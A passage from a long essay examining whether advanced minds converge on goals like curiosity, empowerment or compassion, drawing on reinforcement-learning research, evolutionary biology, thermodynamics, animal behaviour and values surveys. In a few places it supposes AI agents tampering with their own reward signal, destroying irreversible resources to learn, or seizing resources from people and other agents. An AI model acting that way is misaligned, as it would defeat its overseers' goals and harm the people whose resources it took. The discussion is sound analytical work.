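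The maximum-occupancy agents are the closest of these to the playful, growing minds that believers in convergence describe. But their behaviour is interesting mainly because hunger, predators and the risk of falling over limit what they can do. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that the best strategy in open space with few constraints is a random walk. A superintelligence with this goal and no serious threats might behave almost randomly, which few people would regard as a richer pattern of existence.

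### Curiosity and the screen of noise

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the score or a signal that a game had ended. They predicted what would happen after each action, and their reward was the size of their error, which encouraged them to explore beyond what they already knew.

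In 75 percent of the Atari games, agents using the best method outscored an agent that acted at random. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies became so long that the game software broke down. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start, where they could already predict everything.

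Burda and colleagues suggest that this worked so well because people design games to keep introducing players to new things, so a player who looks for novelty tends to make progress. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curiosity helped little, and a curious agent sometimes did worse than a random one. The link between curiosity and success may therefore reflect game design more than intelligence, since nobody arranges a desert or a stock market so that seeking novelty leads to progress.

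Another well-known weakness of this kind of curiosity is that it can draw agents to things they can never learn to predict. Burda and colleagues put agents in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room furthest from the start. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that changed channel at random whenever the agent pressed a button. Because the channels were random, the agent's prediction errors, and so its curiosity rewards, never ran out. The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, though some still learned to reach the reward in the maze after very long training.

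Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, described a remedy in 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). The programmer rewards a fall in the agent's errors rather than the errors themselves. If the agent's error on a puzzle drops from 10 to 4 and then to 2, it receives rewards of 6 and then 2. If its error on random noise stays at 10, it receives nothing and moves on. Such progress is difficult to measure reliably. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new way to measure it but still describes the general problem as open.

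### Agents that seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau, now at Google DeepMind, studied the same problem in ideal agents like AIXI. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that one reason to define these "knowledge-seeking agents" was to avoid relying on an arbitrary reward. Like AIXI, they weigh many theories about the world against their observations.

Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent valued surprising observations. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts such an agent, as the television did. In 2013, he and his colleagues defined a version that values information gain, which is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which theory is true. Suppose the agent can toss a coin that it knows is fair, or open an envelope that says which of two equally likely theories is true. Each toss gives 1 bit of surprise but no knowledge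 of how the world works. Opening the envelope gives 1 bit of knowledge, once. The first kind of agent could toss the coin forever, while the second would open the envelope and then look for something else to learn.

Seeking knowledge seems the most attractive of these drives, because it rewards understanding rather than variety. But knowledge isn't a completely neutral goal. How much an agent expects to learn from an experiment depends on the theories and probabilities it starts with, and an agent already certain of the result would see no point in running the experiment. An agent can also run out of things to learn. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits of knowledge about them, however long it lives. Once it has nothing left to learn about them, it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

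### Whether universal AI seeks options by itself

An agent that came to value options without being built to seek them would be much better evidence for convergence. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) seems to offer a mathematical result of this kind. Hayashi and Takahashi study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of planning every possible future, and conclude that such agents have an intrinsic drive to keep their options open.

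Their result depends on variational empowerment, which they define as ordinary empowerment minus a gap that measures how far the agent's present behaviour is from the best possible behaviour. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero, so variational empowerment rises. For example, if the agent's situation has an empowerment of 3 bits and the gap starts at 1 bit, variational empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3 bits by the time the agent has finished learning. The situation still offers exactly as many options as before.

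Hayashi and Takahashi still need to show that the agent moves to situations with more options. Their informal argument is that getting the most reward often requires control. That is often true, but it makes control a means to reward, like the power that Turner and colleagues studied. If AIXI received a reward for every moment it spent in the corner of the grid, it would go there and stay, even though that would leave it with 1.58 bits of empowerment instead of 2.32.

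*Active Inference* (2026) comes closer to a case in which options grow without being the goal. It describes an agent that acts to minimise "free energy", roughly the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes. As the agent explored, its empowerment, calculated from its own beliefs, rose even though nobody had asked it to maximise empowerment. But an agent that learns what its actions do will usually discover that it has more control than it thought, whether or not it values control. According to the paper, once an agent starts pursuing an objective, it also considers fewer actions and its empowerment shrinks.

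### Which goals a superintelligence might have

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, contrast two kinds of things a superintelligence might want: external goals and rewards, and drives such as seeking knowledge. An agent that maximises a reward signal might find a way to give itself the highest reward forever, for example by interfering with its own senses, and then stop doing anything useful. They call this trap the "Delusion Box".

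They think a knowledge seeker would avoid the box because it would become boring once the agent knew how it worked. They also expect a knowledge seeker to avoid stagnation and irreversible changes, and to favour cooperation, since one agent can share knowledge with another without losing it. They state these advantages in a single sentence of the report and offer no experiments. Orseau is one of them, so this isn't an independent assessment of his idea.

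The point about the Delusion Box seems right. The claim about stagnation holds only while there is something left to learn.

The claim about irreversible change is weaker. A knowledge seeker has a reason not to burn down a forest it hasn't studied, because the fire would destroy information. But if the only way to learn how an ecosystem collapses is to make one collapse, it may have a reason to do so, even if the damage can't be undone. Once it had learned everything it could from the forest, its goal would give it no reason to protect the trees.

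Cooperation is also less certain than the report suggests. Two astronomers can both know the mass of a star, but they can't point the same telescope in different directions at the same time. A superintelligence that wanted knowledge would need telescopes, laboratories, computers and electricity, which people may want for other purposes. The report also repeats Omohundro's and Bostrom's case that agents with different goals would seek many of the same means, which should apply to knowledge seekers too. A knowledge seeker would also value its own knowledge, so it might collect information from people without sharing any, or study them as a biologist studies mice. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist driven purely by curiosity could seek power in ways that conflict with human interests.

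Genewein and colleagues treat knowledge as one objective that a superintelligent machine might have, but they don't predict that such machines will come to value it. They say that the specific final goals of such a machine are difficult to predict.

### Three rooms

These drives can lead to different actions even in a simple situation. Suppose an agent can enter one of three rooms and take one action there. The first room has eight levers, and the agent knows that each has a different effect. The second has a screen that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random, whatever the agent does. The third has a sealed envelope that the agent can open or leave shut. It contains one of four equally likely maps.

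| Room | Empowerment | Surprise | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight levers | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random screen | 0 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Sealed envelope, if opened | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment goes to the levers but doesn't have to pull any. One that seeks surprise watches the screen, and one that seeks knowledge opens the envelope. A maximum-occupancy agent that looks only one step ahead, with α set to 1, chooses the levers if β is below 0.3 and the screen if β is higher. If it chooses the levers, it pulls one at random.

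Over a longer period, the agents might behave more alike. The empowerment-seeking agent might open the envelope if a map could lead it to more levers, and the knowledge-seeking agent might use the levers to build a better telescope. Their methods would converge, but their final goals would still differ. Someone who predicts that all minds will come to value "exploration" therefore has to say which of these goals they mean, since a universe full of unused options would be very different from one full of scientific research.

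### One agent's freedom and another's

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe an agent's behavior in one of their experiments as a basic form of altruism. The agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a pet, which moved at random. When the agent valued only the variety of its own actions, the fence was open about half the time. When it gave equal weight to unpredictable results, which included the pet's position, it left the fence open almost all the time. This let the pet roam, but the agent gave up some of its own freedom to use the lever.

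But the agent valued the pet's unpredictability and had no concern for what the pet wanted. It would value a frightened pet running in all directions more than a contented one asleep, and it would open the fence just as readily for a windblown leaf.

An agent that values only its own options can easily reduce someone else's. Suppose two agents stand far apart on a large open grid, and each has one battery that lets it move one square per turn. Each can reach 5 squares, including its own, so each has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of empowerment. If one takes the other's battery, it can move twice per turn and reach 13 squares, which raises its empowerment to log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. The other can't move, so its empowerment drops to zero, and the total falls from 4.64 bits to 3.70.

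In the board game Othello, players compete for legal moves. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a program that learned to maximise its own available moves and minimise its opponent's. The program did this to win, but an agent that valued options for their own sake could also have reason to take them from others when there weren't enough for everyone.

Agents that each maximise their own empowerment don't necessarily conflict. Salge and colleagues report that in some situations one agent can gain only if another loses, but in others all the agents end up with high empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition doesn't directly extend to interacting agents, so researchers also have to decide whose options to count. An agent that maximised the total empowerment of both agents on the grid would leave the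 other's battery alone, but only because its programmer had made the other agent's freedom part of its goal.

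## Whether evolution has a direction

Nobody programmed living things to seek novelty or growth, so the history of life may show where a long process without a designer leads. At first sight, it leads toward greater complexity. Three billion years ago all life was single-celled, and now there are also oak trees, octopuses and people. Spencer and Teilhard both thought something must be pushing or pulling life in this direction.

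The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), explained how life could become more complex without any drive toward complexity. For reasons of chemistry and physics, life began about as simple as it could be, next to what he called the "left wall" of complexity. A lineage beside the wall has almost no room to become simpler, so if lineages change at random, the only unoccupied space they can move into is on the more complex side. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* recounts his comparison with a drunkard who staggers along a pavement with the wall of a bar on one side and ends up away from the wall without trying to go anywhere.

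Suppose 64 lineages start at level 1, the lowest possible level of complexity. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up one level and the other half move down one, except that at level 1 the other half stay where they are.

| Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
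| 4 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

This rule does not favour complexity, yet after six steps the average level has risen from 1 to about 2.5 and one lineage has reached level 7. Level 1 is still the most common level. If every lineage also split in two at each step, there would be 1,280 lineages at level 1 by the end, twenty times as many as at the start.

Gould thought the fossil record seems to show a trend toward complexity because we look only at the few lineages that became more complex, including our own. Bacteria have always been the most common form of life, and they live in more kinds of places than anything else. Life stayed almost entirely single-celled for the first five-sixths of its recorded history, a long delay if complexity is very useful. Many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors and thrived.

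The example shows that the maximum can rise without a drive. But a drive would raise it too, so we need other evidence to tell whether there was one.

### Telling a drive from a random walk

Daniel McShea's *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (1996) counts something as more complex if it has more kinds of parts, or more kinds of interaction between them, whether or not they do anything useful. A wrecked car is therefore as complex as a working one. McShea left usefulness out because researchers who define complexity by what humans have a lot of are bound to find a trend with humans at the top. With a neutral measure, researchers can test whether complex animals are also intelligent.

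One of his tests is whether the simplest members of a group become more complex as the group diversifies. If they do, the trend is probably driven, because in a passive trend, his name for Gould's random walk, some lineages stay near the wall. The test can't rule out a drive, because a weak one may also leave some simple lineages behind.

Another test compares ancestors with their descendants in lineages far from the wall. Suppose 64 lineages start at level 20. Without a drive, about 32 should become more complex and 32 simpler. If a drive makes increases three times as likely as decreases, the numbers should be about 48 and 16. Researchers can also examine how complexity varies among the species in a single branch of the family tree far from the wall. A random walk should spread the species evenly in both directions, while a drive that affects every lineage tends to stretch the branch toward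 greater complexity, as it does the whole tree.

The results in 1996 were mixed. Among aquatic arthropods, such as crustaceans, the minimum number of leg types rose for a while, which suggests a drive. The number of leg types eventually stopped rising, so there may be upper limits as well as lower ones. McShea compared the backbones of ancestors and descendants and found no tendency for complexity to increase. Discover's *Onward and Upward?* reports that most pairs showed no significant change, and that decreases offset the few increases. Corals became less colonial over time, while sponges became more colonial. McShea thought the evidence justified only "an emphatic agnosticism".

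Later studies have found more signs of a drive, though not everywhere. Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, examined the backbones of 1,136 living mammal species. Their main measure increases with the number of vertebrae and with how evenly these are divided between the regions of the back. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has 32 vertebrae above the hips but scores below the southern long-nosed armadillo, which has 21, because 23 of the sloth's are of one kind.

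Li and colleagues found that increases outnumbered decreases. But only about a quarter to a third of the skew in the distribution of species came from within the major groups, where a general drive should show up. They concluded that passive processes were mainly responsible and that a drive also contributed. They estimated ancestral traits from living species, which is less reliable than measuring fossils. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity of the mammalian vertebral column* uses fossils and rejects both a random walk and a steady long-term drive for the lineage that led to mammals. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* reports a driven trend in the genomes of one group of bacteria.

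So Gould was probably wrong if he meant that no lineage tends to become more complex, and right that life as a whole doesn't need such a tendency to produce complex organisms. Much also depends on what people count as complexity. McShea (2021), in *Evolution of Complexity*, separates the number of kinds of parts from the number of levels of parts within parts. Simple cells joined to form complex cells, which joined to form animals, and nobody disputes that the maximum number of levels rose. This is close to the sequence Turchin described. We can't infer what an animal wants from either measure, since an extra kind of vertebra would be useful to both a predator and its prey.

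### Two proposed laws

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon have since argued that there is a tendency toward complexity after all, and that natural selection doesn't cause it. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), they say that diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, although selection and other forces may oppose the tendency. They compare this to a new picket fence, whose pickets start out the same but become less alike over the years as one gets a stain, another a chip and another some mould.

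The same should happen to the segments of a worm. If two segments start at the same length and each randomly grows or shrinks by one unit every generation, their lengths will differ by 1 unit on average after one generation, about 2.2 after four and about 11 after a hundred. This happens without anything pushing them apart, because there are many more ways for them to be different than to be the same.

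Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, propose a different law, under which diversity and complexity stay the same when no evolutionary forces are acting. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a force. Biologists often include mutation and random drift, and without them the worm's segments would stay alike. McShea, Wang and Brandon addressed the need for something measurable in *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law* (2019), which gives equations for separating the change due to their law from the change due to selection and constraint.

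Even if McShea and Brandon's law is right, it gives little reason to hope for richer patterns of existence. As the review of *Biology's First Law* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, the complexity they mean is quite different from functional complexity. An old fence with forty different stains is more complex in their sense than a new one, even though the stains don't make it a better fence.

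In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) make a more ambitious proposal that does concern function. They suggest that physics is missing a law that covers stars, minerals and living things. All three consist of many parts that can combine in a huge number of ways, and some combinations last longer than others. Stars began with mostly hydrogen and helium and have produced the rest of the periodic table. About 20 minerals condensed around the first stars to cool, and the Earth now has more than 5,900 known kinds. Wong and colleagues propose that in any such system "functional information" will increase if many configurations undergo selection for some function.

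Functional information measures how rare it is to do a job well. In symbols,

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that do the job at level E or better. RNA is a chain of units of four kinds, so a chain of five units can take 4⁵ = 1,024 forms. If 64 of them bind to a certain chemical with at least a given strength, the functional information at that strength is log₂(1,024/64), or 4 bits. If selection favours stronger binding until only 2 forms are good enough, the functional information rises to 9 bits. The maximum is 10 bits, when a single form binds best.

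Wong and colleagues admit that nobody can yet calculate functional information for most systems of interest, because it requires knowing how well every possible configuration would perform. In a 2024 letter to the journal that published the proposal, the physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein denied that evolution is driven by or toward increasing information and complexity. The law may also be close to true by definition. If selection keeps the configurations that do a job better, and fewer configurations can do it that well, then functional information has to rise. The law could still be useful, but it wouldn't describe a newly discovered force.

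The law also applies to any function that selection favours. Tapeworms have lost their guts because their hosts digest their food, yet they may have gained functional information for living in intestines. A paperclip factory that tested thousands of designs and kept the fastest would also fit the law.

Wong and colleagues claim that selection favours systems that keep inventing new functions. This is the part of their proposal closest to the idea that intelligence converges on common goals. They suggest that art, games and technology may reflect a human desire to experiment, and that curiosity explains much of our success as a species. This is plausible for an animal that lives in changing conditions, but they also note that evolution may slow down where the environment hardly changes.

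### Energy and effective accelerationism

Other people look for the direction in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. The second law holds that the total entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system doesn't decrease. Living things obey this law because they create more disorder around them than they remove from themselves. A growing tree, for example, takes in concentrated sunlight and gives off low-grade heat.

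The physicist Jeremy England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, worked out the least disorder that anything must create when it copies itself. If g is the rate at which it makes copies and δ is the rate at which a copy spontaneously turns back into its ingredients, then each copy requires

total entropy produced ≥ k × ln(g/δ)

where k is a constant of physics. If copying is a thousand times faster than the reverse, the minimum is about 6.9k. If it is a million times faster, the minimum is about 13.8k. Fast, durable replicators therefore have a higher minimum cost. The formula gives a cost and no reason for anything to pay it, just as knowing the least fuel an aeroplane needs to cross the Atlantic doesn't show that any aeroplane will.

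England later suggested that matter may sometimes organise itself to absorb energy. When light or vibration shakes a group of particles, changes that use up a lot of energy are hard to undo, so the particles may get stuck in arrangements that happened to absorb it well. In *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks* (2017), Jordan Horowitz and England simulated random reactions among 25 chemicals. In some runs the chemicals settled into rare states that drew unusually strongly on the available energy.

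Depending on the system, matter may settle into states that absorb a lot of energy or into quiet ones. In *Low rattling* (2021), Pavel Chvykov, Thomas Berrueta and colleagues, including England, confined small robots with flapping arms in a ring. The robots fell into coordinated dances and tended to end up in the arrangements that jostled them least. *Statistical physics of self-replication* and its successors may help explain how something lifelike could start, but none of them shows that matter tends toward intelligence.

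*Beyond the Second Law*, a 2025 article, argues for a broader tendency, in which Darwinian evolution leads to increasing entropy production. It also objects that Gould's wall puts the many ways of being complex on a single line, and McShea would agree with that objection. But a rise in entropy production wouldn't have to favour minds, because things without minds can release energy faster. A resting person gives off more than 1 watt per kilogram, compared with about 0.0002 for the Sun, but a kilogram of dry wood that burns in an hour gives off about 4,000 watts.

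Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, bases its programme on this physics. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The movement's founding notes describe its aim as following the "will of the universe", their term for a thermodynamic bias toward larger and more intelligent civilisations that capture more energy. The movement therefore holds that people should speed up technology and AI.

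The argument depends on three claims. The first is that physics favours whatever captures the most energy, and the robots in the ring are evidence against it. The second is that intelligence is the best way to capture energy. This may be true of civilisations, but fires capture energy without intelligence. The third is that helping this process along is good. No measurement could establish that, because the fact that physics favours a process doesn't show that people should help it.

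A better version of the argument leaves out thermodynamics and relies on selection. Civilisations that seek energy and knowledge may outgrow those that don't, just as the copiers came to outnumber the pi machine. But the movement's urgency is a little odd if growth will prevail without supporters. If supporters do make a difference, the outcome depends partly on what people choose. Verdon could answer that people can delay a tendency even if it is real.

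England, an Orthodox rabbi as well as a physicist, has seen his work used this way before. In Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017), a character uses it to argue that God is unnecessary. England replied in the Wall Street Journal that physics is a very useful way of talking about the world but can't cover everything that needs to be said about human life.

### Running evolution again

Random walks and energy flows would matter less if evolution kept arriving at the same outcome, but Gould thought it wouldn't. In his account, humans exist because of thousands of accidents. Without the asteroid that hit the Earth 65 million years ago, he thought, dinosaurs would still dominate and mammals would still be small and insignificant, as they had been for 100 million years.

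Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who studied many of the same fossils as Gould, drew the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected hundreds of cases of convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages evolve similar traits. For example, octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, and bats and toothed whales both find prey by echolocation. He argued that only a few ways of surviving work well, that lineages repeatedly evolve them, and that something like human intelligence was therefore nearly inevitable.

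His examples show that some outcomes are repeatable, but it's hard to tell how many. He counted the cases where evolution produced the same outcome, but to work out how likely an outcome is, we would also need to count the cases where it could have happened and didn't. New Zealand had no land mammals except bats for many millions of years, and birds took over many of the roles that mammals fill elsewhere, but none of them became anything like a human. Flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while language and science have appeared only once, as far as we know. Nobody can estimate a probability with much confidence from one case, particularly when we wouldn't be here to discuss it if it hadn't happened.

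In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain and gave them all the same diet, a little glucose each day. The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. All twelve populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on the citrate and became far more numerous. None of the other eleven had done the same after more than 75,000 generations.

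Lenski's team had frozen samples along the way, so they could restart that population from different points in its past. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that the ability evolved again only in bacteria from about generation 20,000 or later, apparently because some earlier mutation had made it possible. This result seems to support Gould, although how repeatable an outcome is depends on how strongly the environment favors it. When Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) gave *E. coli* almost nothing to eat except citrate, many separate cultures evolved the ability to use it, some within about a dozen generations.

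The twelve populations all evolved faster growth, but they did so in different ways, even though they also shared an ancestor and a diet. This is some evidence for convergence on means. But conditions in the flasks selected for faster growth, so the result isn't evidence that bacteria in a different environment would have evolved the same way.

### Evolution inside computers

Programs can evolve much faster than bacteria, and researchers can change the rules. In Tierra, a system the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs competed for computer memory by copying themselves. The first program was 80 instructions long. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved that used their neighbours' copying code, and later a program evolved that could copy itself with only 22. Shorter programs copied themselves faster, so selection here favoured simplicity.

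Complexity increased in another system, Avida, where programs earned extra computing time by solving logic problems. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues ran 50 populations, and 23 of them evolved to solve the hardest problem. When the researchers gave no reward for the easier problems, none of 50 populations solved the hardest one. The complexity of bodies also depended on circumstances in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, where virtual creatures evolved to travel over various kinds of terrain. In several icy landscapes, their bodies became more complex as they got better at moving.

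None of these systems has kept producing important new things the way life on Earth has. They usually produce surprises for a while, then settle down or produce variations on earlier results. Open-endedness researchers have tried larger worlds, changing problems and rewards for novelty, but they still have no agreed example of a system that keeps producing new things indefinitely.

Language models have given artificial evolution a new source of variation, because a model can suggest sensible changes to a program, whereas random mutation would usually break it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues had coding agents rewrite their own code and kept an archive of the results, including some agents that weren't the best at the time. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. This is impressive progress,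 but toward a goal the researchers had fixed. An agent that pursued something else would have scored badly and left few descendants.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to an open-ended contest in *Digital Red Queen*. They used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1980s game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to beat all the earlier ones. The programs became better at fighting opponents they had never faced, and programs from separate runs came to behave more alike.

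Core War is one of the clearest artificial examples of convergence. The programs converged on strategies rather than goals, since they all had the same aim throughout, which was to survive and destroy the others. The same language model also wrote all of them, which may explain some of the similarity. If selection in a contest does lead to a common way of behaving, Core War suggests that it could be one people would not want to live alongside.

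### Similar abilities and different goals

Animals are better evidence about goals because their lineages are older and nobody designed them. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs to pull grubs out of holes, and chimpanzees fish for termites with stems. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago and probably never used tools this way. In *The Mentality of Crows* (2004), Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that crows and apes separately evolved similar kinds of reasoning in brains with very different structures.

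Octopuses are an even better test, because our common ancestor with them lived well over 500 million years ago and may have resembled a small worm. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, yet octopuses solve puzzles, open jars and carry coconut shells to hide in later. Intelligence of some kind has clearly evolved more than once, and Conway Morris is right that Gould underestimates this.

A crow, a chimpanzee and an octopus have similar abilities, but they use them to lead very different lives. Chimpanzees spend years learning from their mothers and much of their adult lives making alliances. Most octopuses live alone, die within a year or two and will eat smaller octopuses. Western scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide food and later move it if another jay was watching. Emery and Clayton found that only jays that had stolen food themselves did this. The jays seem to use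 their own experience of stealing to predict what a thief will do, but this serves the same purpose as a simpler bird's habit of guarding its food.

These animals all seek food and avoid injury, as Bostrom expected of aliens, and natural selection easily explains these shared goals. Curiosity is a more interesting case. Ravens slide down snowy slopes for no obvious reason. Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson (1999) gave eight octopuses a floating bottle, and two of them repeatedly blew it into a current that brought it back, like someone bouncing a ball. If this was play, very distantly related animals have come to enjoy exploring.

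This curiosity is probably the best evidence from biology for a shared final goal related to growth. It fits the idea that selection makes exploration enjoyable when an animal can't calculate what it will need to know. But the curiosity is limited. An octopus investigates a bottle, but as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't want its surroundings to become more complex.

### Whether cleverer animals are kinder

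Goertzel thinks that compassion, as well as curiosity, comes with intelligence. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he points out that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and also have more compassion and warmth. He says humans have a broader compassion than most other mammals because our greater intelligence lets us empathise with creatures unlike ourselves.

The thousands of mammal species all inherited milk and maternal care from the same ancestors, so comparing them with reptiles provides closer to one piece of evidence than thousands. Mammals also differ from most reptiles in both how clever they are and how they raise their young. To separate these two explanations, we need clever animals that don't look after one another, and animals that do but aren't especially clever.

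Intelligence and care for others can occur separately in animals. Octopuses are intelligent but show little sign of caring about each other, and although a mother guards her eggs until she dies, she never raises her young. Prairie voles aren't known for their intelligence, but they form lasting pairs and groom a distressed partner, which closely related meadow voles mostly don't do. Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern (2020) tested two parrot species with large brains for their size. African greys passed tokens to a neighbour who could exchange them for food, even when they couldn't get any food themselves, while blue-headed macaws hardly ever did.

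Violence doesn't decline with intelligence either. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. The two species are about equally intelligent and about equally closely related to us. The researchers counted 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings among the chimpanzees and one suspected killing among the bonobos, though fewer people have watched bonobos, and for less time. José María Gómez and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, compared causes of death in 1,024 mammal species. They estimated from our position in the family tree that other humans caused about 2 percent of early human deaths, around six times the equivalent share for the ancestor of all mammals. Social and territorial species tended to be more violent. Bottlenose dolphins, among the most intelligent animals in the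 sea, sometimes kill porpoises without eating them.

The most direct test I know of is *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014), which compared helpfulness across species in the same experiment. Judith Burkart and colleagues gave 24 groups of primates, from 15 species including humans, an apparatus that let one animal deliver food to the others without getting any itself. The best predictor of a species' helpfulness was how much animals other than the mother care for infants. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys in which fathers and older siblings carry the babies, were very helpful. Chimpanzees helped little, though they are much more intelligent. Humans, who also share the care of their children, were among the most helpful.

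Goertzel is right that intelligence can extend the reach of compassion, which these studies don't measure. People can worry about a famine on another continent, and some send money, but a marmoset doesn't know that other continents exist. Intelligence seems to extend concern that is already there, and it can extend hostility in the same way. Planning a war against people one has never met also takes considerable intelligence.

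If the concern comes from a history of raising young together, we have no reason to expect it in a machine that has neither that history nor a substitute for it. Training on human writing might be a partial substitute.

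## What human history and the silence of the sky show

Animals differ in both intelligence and inherited temperament, so it's hard to tell what intelligence does by itself. Human history allows another comparison, because people's genes have changed little in the last few centuries while many societies have become much richer and better educated. If knowledge and reflection lead minds toward freedom, these societies should have moved toward it and become more alike.

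### Emancipative values

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people put obedience to the group first while they are poor and insecure, and care more about self-expression as they grow richer. Christian Welzel calls the outlook of richer societies "emancipative values". According to Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Welzel thinks that wealth and security lead people to adopt these values, and that the values then lead them to build democracies.

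The evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples since 1981 and now covers more than a hundred countries. Welzel's index combines twelve of its questions. The Quality of Government Institute's *Emancipative Values Index*, a database entry, groups them into four areas: reproductive choice, gender equality, people's voice and personal autonomy. The questions include whether divorce can be justified, whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, whether protecting free speech should be a priority, and whether children should learn independence or obedience.

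The index is the average of four scores, each from 0 to 1, for reproductive choice, gender equality, voice and autonomy. Many of the questions are about other people's freedom, so the index matches Goertzel's hope that minds will value choice for everyone more closely than a count of an agent's own options would.

In *Freedom Rising* (2013), Welzel reports that these values are spreading and attributes this to a human desire for emancipation. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a critique in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that the index rose in countries that were already democracies in 1995 but hardly changed elsewhere. Across 29 countries that were not fully free in 1995, the average rose from 0.35 in the first survey to 0.36 in the latest. Colombia rose from 0.29 to 0.43, but Bangladesh fell from 0.38 to 0.30. China fell from 0.41 to 0.39 even though it became far richer.

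Much of the dispute is about how Welzel estimates values in years without surveys. If people of 25 now score 0.45 and people of 65 score 0.35, he infers that the older group also scored about 0.35 forty years ago. This assumes that people keep the values of their youth. If they become more conservative with age, the older group may have scored 0.45 at 25, and society may not have changed. According to the critique, Welzel's method also raises every country's estimate a little each year, so it would produce an upward trend from almost any data. His estimates imply that people in Saudi Arabia today are more liberal than Swedes were between the world wars.

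The index also did badly as a forecast. It implied that 37 countries would become more democratic after 2013. By 2020, seven had done so, nine had become less democratic and the rest had stayed the same. Seven years is a short time to test a theory about change over generations, but so far the results give little support to the idea that freedom follows wealth everywhere.

Even if Welzel were right about the trend, societies could all move toward freedom without becoming more alike. Inglehart expected this. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, quotes his view that cultures change along "parallel trajectories", like cars driving in the same direction and staying a mile apart.

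### Values that moved apart

Jackson and Medvedev tested whether countries' values were becoming more alike. They used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in at least two waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that appeared in every wave, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated each country's average. They used the standard deviation of these averages to measure how much the countries differed.

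The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. Talhelm reports a 28 percent increase across all 40 questions. Answers to the questions most closely related to emancipative values tended to diverge fastest, mainly because rich Western countries moved away from the rest.

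Later waves included more of the world, which could have produced this result, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but didn't move significantly further apart after that. Across all the questions, a country's average distance from the global midpoint typically grew by only about 0.003 per wave on the scale from 0 to 1.

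Two pairs of countries show how varied the changes were.

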